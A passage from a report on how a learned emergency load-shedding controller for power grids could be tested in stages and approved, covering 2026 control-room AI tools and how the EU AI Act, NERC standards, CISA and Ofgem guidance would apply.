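Simulation does not establish how a policy will behave with real measurements, equipment and people. A developer can add these in stages, running less expensive tests that could reveal problems before taking on each new risk. The conditions below are proposals for a fast load-shedding controller.

| Stage | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | The contingency study is complete and the developers have frozen the policy | The policy makes a timely first cut in every event that needed one, and no cut in the others |
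| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | The owner has chosen the final equipment | Commands match those in simulation and arrive in time, even with one component failed |
| Shadow running | Live measurements are fast enough and the controller's output cannot reach a breaker | Two summers pass without an unexplained cut |
| Advice to operators | Operators have trained with the tool | Operators catch most planted errors and reject few good recommendations |
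| Closed-loop action within tight limits | The reliability coordinator has approved the scheme, and relays stand behind it | The owner can justify each higher limit with a new study |

In a replay, engineers feed recorded measurements to the policy and note what it would have done. This shows how the policy handles real noise and gaps in the data. A PNNL-type controller needs ten readings a second, so only recordings from fast sensors are usable. As in a blackout investigation, replay can test only the policy's first load cut. Real events are also scarce. If a utility has six suitable recordings of emergencies that called for load shedding and the policy passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 39 percent.

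In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the controller's actual computer, communication links and relays to a real-time simulator so they can measure delays. Suppose the sensor takes 40 milliseconds, the message to the controller 30, the calculation 10, the command 30 and the breaker 60, or 170 milliseconds in total. The controller decides every 100 milliseconds, so it would decide again before its first cut had taken effect and might order a second cut that the grid did not need.

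These tests can also expose wiring mistakes, lost messages and overloaded processors. But the voltages still come from a model of the grid, so the tests cannot correct the model's mistakes. At a minute each, 30,000 tests would take three weeks.

In shadow running, the controller receives live data and engineers log the cuts it would have ordered. This is the best test for mistaken actions, because a year contains 8,760 hours of real measurements. If a year's log contains no mistaken cuts, the rule of three gives an upper bound on their rate of about one in 2,900 hours. But most of those hours are calm and cool. If only the 400 hours in which the utility would have armed the controller are comparable, the upper bound is three mistaken cuts a year. Two clean summers would lower it to 1.5 a year, which may be tolerable only if the cuts are small.

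Shadow running is much weaker evidence about failures to act. Two years would contain about four emergencies, and four clean results would leave an upper bound of 53 percent on the rate of such failures. The relays would also be shedding load during those emergencies, so engineers could not tell from the recovery whether the policy's own cuts would have been enough.

During the advice stage, the owner can learn whether operators understand the tool and why they reject some recommendations. With a fast controller, operators would review the cuts it plans for each possible outage. Because operators filter out some bad advice, the policy might do worse alone, even if results at this stage are good.

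Closed-loop action is the only stage in which the policy's own cuts affect the real grid. It should begin in one area, with a cap low enough that the largest wrong action is harmless to the rest of the system. A low cap also limits what the owner can learn. In the earlier three-bus example, a 25 MW cut would raise voltage by only 0.0025 p.u., which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation and gives little indication of what a 500 MW cut would do.

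Ten years of closed-loop operation at two emergencies a year would provide 20 real tests. Even if the policy passed them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, so that record would not justify removing the relays that back it up. A single unexplained cut or missed emergency should return the controller to shadow running at once.

Zhu (2026), in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*, describes a plan from South China University of Technology that would also bring language-model agents into grid control rooms in stages. The agents would start with demanding tasks such as forecasting and accident analysis, then spread to other control desks, and finally coordinate the grid under human supervision. The designers would build trust in low-risk situations and gradually widen the agents' authority. That is sensible for routine work, but success in low-risk situations is poor evidence of how the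 agents would perform in an emergency. The climate scientist Chen Deliang told the Xinhua news agency (Lu, 2026, *AI赋能电力 如何更好守住万家灯火*) that extreme weather is most dangerous for energy systems and is also where AI errs most easily, because there are so few historical samples.

### Control-room tools in 2026

Most tools now in control rooms are at the advice stage, and some of the best known do not use reinforcement learning. TenneT's GridOptions calculates power flows for every relevant way of connecting nine Dutch 110 kV substations, then searches for good combinations (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). Its suggestions for the next day often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

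TenneT's developers found that new suggestions every day took too long to compute and were too hard for operators to understand. In the first deployment, they therefore used a fixed shortlist and updated it perhaps once a month, after discussing new entries with operators. Developers of a learned controller could do the same by letting the policy choose only among actions that people have already studied.

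Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users. Every operator completed the tasks, some with help, and average trust was 69 out of 100. Usability scored 92, but only three operators rated it, and the team had picked two of them for doing well in the first round. The test included no poor suggestions, so it did not measure whether operators would catch one.

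AI4REALNET, an EU research project that runs until March 2027, studies reinforcement learning for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Its goals range from full human control to full AI control. According to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary on the EU's research website CORDIS, its test protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, and includes programs that simulate equipment failures and cyberattacks. A shared protocol is valuable in a field that had almost none in January 2024, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Parallel System Based Quantitative Assessment and Self-evolution for Artificial Intelligence*.

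The project's grid software, AINETUS, is now at LF Energy, an open-source foundation, in the "Sandbox" stage. According to LF Energy's *AINETUS*, the software currently helps operators relieve congestion, while voltage control and studies of the grid's stability during disturbances are only planned. In a presentation also titled *AINETUS*, the project's coordinator, Bessa, describes a component that tries to predict when a learned controller is about to fail, which could be useful in shadow running. The presentation gives April 2026 as the planned date for integrating the software on a virtual machine at RTE.

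The programme for LF Energy's September 2026 summit in Berlin listed a live demonstration by Jendrian (2026) of a learned adviser that proposes switching actions after a line fails. Its developers train it with the same kind of single-failure analysis that operators use, but on a public benchmark network.

Britain's system operator, NESO, found that switching tools of this general kind were partly developed and in use at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. In most cases, support staff run the simulations and advise the control room. NESO estimates that full automation would cost £50 million to £100 million over several years.

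### Tools that act without approval

The Swiss national grid operator's "Optimizer Autopilot" is a clear example of closed-loop control. It forecasts the gap between generation and demand, selects the cheapest offers of balancing energy and activates them automatically. Swissgrid (2026) says the tool entered regular operation between January and May 2025. Operators regularly check the results.

The Autopilot began as an advisory tool that operators hardly used, partly because it took too much time. Interns in the control centre helped raise its usage until the automated version was ready. An owner should treat high usage as evidence of adoption, not of safety. The risk was also much lower than with load shedding, because operators can usually correct a poor purchase of balancing energy with the next one, whereas a mistaken load cut immediately leaves customers without power. Swissgrid calls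 the tool AI but does not describe it as reinforcement learning.

China has several tools close to live operation, and their degree of autonomy varies:

- **Xiong'an:** A dispatch assistant has been on trial since February 2026 and had helped with more than 20 abnormal events by late July. Each instruction needs a safety check, human confirmation and a full log, according to Li (2026), in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*.
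- **Shenzhen:** A language-model system filters alarms and, since this year, has contributed to "self-healing" on the 10 kV local network, which restores power in 1.5 minutes on average. Science and Technology Daily's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026) does not specify whether a person approves the switching.
- **Shaoyang:** A control terminal on a local network in Hunan province makes its own decisions about coordinating generation, storage and demand. It was in a first demonstration in August 2026, according to a manufacturer's statement in Yicai's *威胜信息AI智能控制终端首次挂网运行* (2026).
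- **Jiangsu:** Engineers installed an earlier reinforcement-learning prototype for routine voltage control in the provincial control centre. It exchanged data with the centre's main computer system every five minutes, which is far too slow for a voltage collapse.

None of these tools disconnects customers on its own to save a transmission grid. The Swiss and Chinese projects show that utilities will automate routine balancing and may let AI help restore local networks, but their operating records cannot replace tests of emergency load shedding.

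### The evidence file

An owner who wants approval for a learned load-shedding controller could organise the evidence by claim. Someone other than the developers needs to check each claim, and each claim needs a condition, agreed in advance, that would end the approval. Without such a condition, the owner could explain away each bad result. The owner should disarm the controller as soon as any of these conditions is met.

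| Claim | Evidence | Who checks it | What would withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy acts in time when the grid needs it | Results for every listed event, targeted tests of rare events, and an adversarial search | Planning coordinator, with a separate test team | A missed or late cut in a real emergency, or a new failure on a listed event |
| It does not act when the grid does not need it | Proofs for normal readings, replay, and the shadow-running log | Reliability coordinator | One unexplained cut |
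| Its largest wrong action is tolerable | Simulations of the largest cut the cap allows, with and without a disturbance | Planning coordinator | Changes in load or equipment that push the result outside the limits |
| The grid survives if the policy does nothing | Every event that the grid must withstand, simulated with the relays alone | Planning coordinator | A failure by the relays on any of those events |
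| The simulator is good enough | Comparisons with recorded disturbances, and tests in a second model | Engineers who did not build the simulator | A real disturbance that differs from the simulation by more than an agreed margin |
| The equipment works in time | Hardware-in-the-loop and functional tests | Protection engineers outside the development team | A delay longer than any in the tests |
| Operators can stop it | Timed drills, including planted errors | Training staff and the reliability coordinator | Repeated failure to disarm it within the target time |
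| The approved version is the one running | A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, and the change log | Reliability coordinator | Any mismatch |

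## What rules on AI add to grid rules

Grid reliability rules apply to a controller because of what it does to the grid, whether or not it uses AI. Governments have also begun to write rules about AI, some of which would apply to a learned controller. The EU's AI Act is binding, but the relevant part does not take effect until December 2027. The American and British documents on AI in energy are mostly voluntary guidance.

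### When the EU's AI Act covers a grid controller

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its most demanding requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. Developers must meet the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses such a system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI intended solely to improve performance, efficiency or convenience has no safety function.

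A PNNL-type controller probably meets both parts of the definition. It is meant to prevent a voltage collapse, which could leave a whole city without power, and a mistaken cut could disconnect people who depend on medical equipment at home.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) date from May, before the new definition, and are narrower. They cover only AI that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which is close to what the industry association Eurelectric (2025) had requested. Emergency load shedding is much like one of the draft's six safety functions, which is to trigger an action, such as a safe stop, when a dangerous condition occurs. A utility would therefore have a weak argument that load shedding is not covered because it protects the service rather than the equipment.

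The Commission's electricity examples don't include a controller that acts on the grid by itself. The closest comparison is road traffic, where AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but a platform that only analyses traffic flow is not. By that logic, a controller that opens breakers would be high-risk.

Advisory tools are harder to classify. The Commission lists an AI system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. One product could easily fit both descriptions. The Commission also says that human involvement does not affect the classification, yet it excludes an outage-warning tool from the high-risk category partly because the tool does not act by itself. Its web page *Critical Infrastructure* repeats these examples, so the developer of a tool like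 TenneT's GridOptions would have little guidance.

### Exemptions and the 2027 deadline

A grid controller could fall outside the high-risk rules for several reasons:

- **The user:** Under the draft guidelines, the rules apply only if a member state has identified the company using the AI as a critical entity. That could leave out a small local network.
- **Nuclear plants:** Safety components in nuclear energy production are outside this category, though those in a nuclear plant's electricity equipment may be inside it.
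- **Minor tasks:** A developer can claim an exemption for AI that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work. Emergency load shedding is neither.
- **Age:** A system already on the market or in service before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The July amendment moved the deadline for systems of this kind from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, mainly because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were not ready.

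The age exemption could discourage retraining. Suppose a utility installs a controller in November 2027. It can keep using the controller, and buy more units of the same model, without meeting the high-risk requirements. If it retrains the policy in 2029 because a large data centre has opened nearby, a regulator could reasonably call that a significant change, and the full requirements would apply. The utility would save money by keeping a policy that no longer suits its grid.

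Backup relays should not be enough to exempt a controller from being classified as high-risk, because they cannot prevent a mistaken cut. But the Commission says that classification should take into account whether a backup could prevent the harm, so a utility with well-tuned relays behind its controller might argue that the controller is not high-risk.

### What the Act would require

These are the main requirements for a high-risk system, with the nearest grid rule for each.

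| AI Act requirement | What a load-shedding controller would need | Nearest grid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A list of ways the policy could cause harm, which the developer keeps up to date | PRC-012-2 review, then an evaluation every five years |
| Data governance | Reasons for the choice of simulated faults, load models and measurements | Validation of planning models, but not of training data |
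| Logging | Automatic records of what the controller did | Analysis of every operation and failure to operate |
| Human oversight | People who understand the controller's limits and can stop it | Operators' authority to act and give instructions |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Stated performance, and protection against faulty inputs and attacks | Contingency studies and NERC's cyber security standards |

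Letting operators arm the controller, limit its actions and switch it off could satisfy the oversight requirement, which does not require a person to approve every action. If the controller has to act within 1.5 seconds, there is too little time for that approval.

The accuracy requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a correctly stated average would not tell a planner which contingencies the policy fails.

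The Act also relies heavily on developers to check their own work. Its listed uses include electricity supply, but according to the July amendment, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. PRC-012-2 is stricter because it requires outside review by the reliability coordinator.

### North American regulators

FERC and NERC appear to have no order or standard specifically for learned controllers, and no project in NERC's draft work plan explicitly mentions AI tools. Whether PRC-012-2 or another reliability standard applies would therefore depend on what the controller does.

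NERC has said more about the benefits of AI than about how to approve it. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024, lists voltage control, stability control and "instant decision-making to manage load" among the possible uses, but proposes no new standard. NERC called its view preliminary and had little support for the list. It cited a 2016 slide presentation and had also reviewed some AI-generated information.

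NERC also suggested that AI could adjust protection settings that people now change by hand. That would raise the same problem as retraining, because an emergency might occur under settings that no engineer had reviewed. NERC's white paper later that year was more cautious and gave operators the final input.

Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up the studies that new power plants and large customers need before they connect. Federal funding does not replace approval, so a load-shedding controller from this programme would still need a PRC-012-2 review.

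The proposed 2026 standards for computational loads apply to data centres as consumers of power, not to AI as a controller. The draft that Walton described would cover a 60 MW data centre connected at 100 kV whatever its computers were doing, but not a small computer running a load-shedding policy in a substation.

### Guidance from security agencies and Ofgem

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries published it in December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the writing.

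CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice, taken literally, would rule out most uses of a fast load-shedding controller. But they also recommend safety thresholds and automatic fallback to conventional equipment, which would suit the controller much better than human approval of each action. They are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

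Some of their advice is more specific than the grid rules. Owners should:

- check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI;
- record the AI's actions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them apart from a person's or another machine's;
- require suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI could act inappropriately;
- compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

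The last point is especially useful for load shedding. Suppose a controller sheds load in two real emergencies a year and once a year by mistake. A third of its load-shedding events are then mistakes, even though one error a year may look like a low rate for a device that makes millions of decisions.

In *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, gives neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples of AI that "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". It therefore tells companies to look at the whole system around the AI, including guardrails, independent monitoring and conventional safety equipment. It also warns that badly implemented AI could shut equipment down inappropriately and start a cascade.

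Ofgem considers its existing regulatory framework appropriate for AI and describes its AI guidance as good practice that supplements that framework. Companies can discuss a proposed use with experts at Ofgem's AI Reg Lab, but taking part does not mean that Ofgem has authorised or endorsed the use (Ofgem, *AI Reg Lab*, 2026).

### Where AI rules go further, and where grid rules do

Much of this duplicates grid practice. A utility that has the contingency results, operator drills and logs described in earlier sections could reuse most of them to comply with the AI Act or follow the guidance. The extra work would be mainly paperwork if regulators accepted the same evidence.

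Most importantly, rules on AI require a developer to justify which faults a policy trained on. Grid rules cover the finished scheme and the models that planners use, but they don't require this. A reviewer who knew that every PNNL training fault left all lines in service would know to test the policy on faults that disconnect lines.

The AI Act also applies directly to developers. NERC's standards apply to owners, operators and users of the main grid, so they don't cover a company that only sells software. If a supplier discovered a flaw in a control policy that ten utilities used, NERC could require each utility to fix its scheme but could not order the supplier to warn them.

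Grid rules are much more exact than AI rules about physical consequences. TPL-001 and PRC-012-2 specify which failures the grid must survive, including some failures of a remedial action scheme itself. The AI Act has no comparable list for electricity, so a planner could still reject a controller that meets the Act's general requirements.

### Who accepts the remaining risk, and who pays

Even a well-tested controller can fail. Suppose the evidence suggests that it may wrongly disconnect 300 MW of load once in 50 years. The owner might accept that risk because the controller keeps more customers connected in real emergencies. But the customers who lose power may not be the ones who benefit, and a neighbouring utility may have to deal with the sudden rise in voltage.

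PRC-012-2 requires the reliability coordinator to approve the scheme but doesn't specify who accepts the risk that an approved policy will be wrong. The AI Act requires developers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but doesn't define that level for a power grid. Ofgem comes closest to an answer by saying that the organisation using the AI must decide whether it can tolerate the risk. That is reasonable when the organisation bears most of the harm, but a blackout mainly harms other people, so a public regulator should set and publish the limit on that risk for emergency load shedding.

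Liability is equally unsettled. Suppose the learned controller cuts power to a factory because the simulator used to train it misrepresented air conditioners. The supplier blames the load data it received from the utility. The utility replies that the reliability coordinator approved the scheme, and the operator who armed it followed the written procedure. If everyone complied with NERC's standards, NERC has no violation to penalise, even though the factory has lost a day's production.

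Contracts and each country's general law of negligence and defective products would determine who should compensate the factory, since neither the grid rules nor the AI rules do. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend assigning clear roles in advance to avoid confusion over liability, and Ofgem holds companies accountable for the consequences of the AI they use, but neither position settles how a court would divide the cost between a utility and its supplier.

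### Whether learned controllers need their own standard

The argument against a dedicated AI standard is that existing standards already cover the effects on the grid. A mistaken 500 MW cut does the same damage whether a neural network or a faulty relay caused it, and PRC-012-2 applies to both. A separate AI standard could duplicate or contradict the PRC-012-2 review. Ofgem argues that detailed rules would have to anticipate every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes quickly. The trade association Energy UK (2025) also opposed new requirements or AI-specific reporting for licensed companies "at this time".

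The EU's delay supports this caution. Lawmakers set a deadline before the technical standards were ready, then had to postpone it by 16 months. No transmission grid is known to use a learned controller for emergency load shedding, so anyone writing a detailed standard now would have little operating experience to draw on.

Supporters of a dedicated standard can point to specific gaps. PRC-012-2 does not mention retraining, and its definition of a remedial action scheme excludes fifty relays that run the same trained network on local measurements. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT systems rather than industrial control, and their own guidance is voluntary. The consultancy Oxera argues for AI rules specific to the energy sector. Ofgem's position also has some tension, because it considers its framework appropriate for systems that it says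 nobody can fully test.

Ofgem has not yet decided whether current approaches to AI assurance are sufficient. In its *AI assurance call for input* (2026), it asked what testing, audit or independent validation could show that a company has controlled the risks before deployment. The answers, due by August 12, would help it decide, according to *AI assurance in the energy sector*. The British government also commissioned an independent review of AI in electricity networks, with a final report due by summer 2026, according to *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025).

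For North America, amending PRC-012-2 and the definition behind it would be better than writing a separate AI standard. The amendments could be short:

- Retraining counts as a change to the scheme's logic and requires a new review.
- Relays that share a trained network count as one scheme, even if they never communicate.
- The owner's submission must describe the simulator, the training faults and the reward.
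- The approval must state the highest failure rate that the regulator will accept, for missed emergencies and for mistaken cuts.

These changes would keep the existing reviewers and tests and apply only to schemes that contain a trained policy. They would not bind software suppliers, so each owner would still need a contract requiring its supplier to provide the training records and report any flaws it finds later.
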